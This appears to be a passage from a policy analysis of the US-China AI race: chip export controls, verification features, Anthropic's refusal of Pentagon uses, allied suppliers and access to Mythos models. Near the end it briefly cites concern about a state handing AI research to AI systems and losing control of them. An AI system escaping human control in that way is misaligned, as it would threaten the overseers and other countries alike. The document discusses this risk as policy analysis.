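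McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might be close to the most the present relationship allows. He thinks talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which supports Anthropic's view. Ding thinks tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if governments wanted to use features built into chips to check an agreement. American-designed chips could carry such features, but if the controls forced China to rely on its own chips, China would have to agree to add them.

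Anthropic and Ding could both be right. A longer lead might make China more willing to accept limits, while the controls that produced the lead might make those limits harder to check. The 2026 talks don't show which effect is larger, because they produced no limits to check.

### Whose lead is it?

A few companies hold most of the American lead, and the US government cannot always use it. When the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, the company refused. On 27 February 2026, the president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Fudan University cites reports that the National Security Agency kept using Mythos despite the directive and that Anthropic sent engineers to help the agency.

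In May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. These agreements protect the government in a quarrel with any one supplier only if the other suppliers' models are about as good. If one company's best model were six months ahead of every other American model, losing access to it would set the government back by about as much as China's current lag. Delaney expects the government to take more control of AI projects if China starts attacking them. That would give the government better access to the models, but it could also convince China that the models were military targets.

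The lead also depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments can make the American controls work or leave large gaps in them. Companies such as ASML and Samsung lose sales in China when their governments cooperate, so those governments need something in return, such as military protection or access to American models.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended its restricted programme for Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, in more than 15 countries. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued its order against foreign access to the company's newer models. Any ally counting on those models learned that Washington could take them away without warning.

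Hendrycks and Khoja say that even friendly countries would have good reason to worry if one state handed its AI research over to AI systems, because a loss of control would threaten them too. If that state were the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow it down without hacking or bombing anything, by delaying the chipmaking machines, chips and memory needed for its next data centre.
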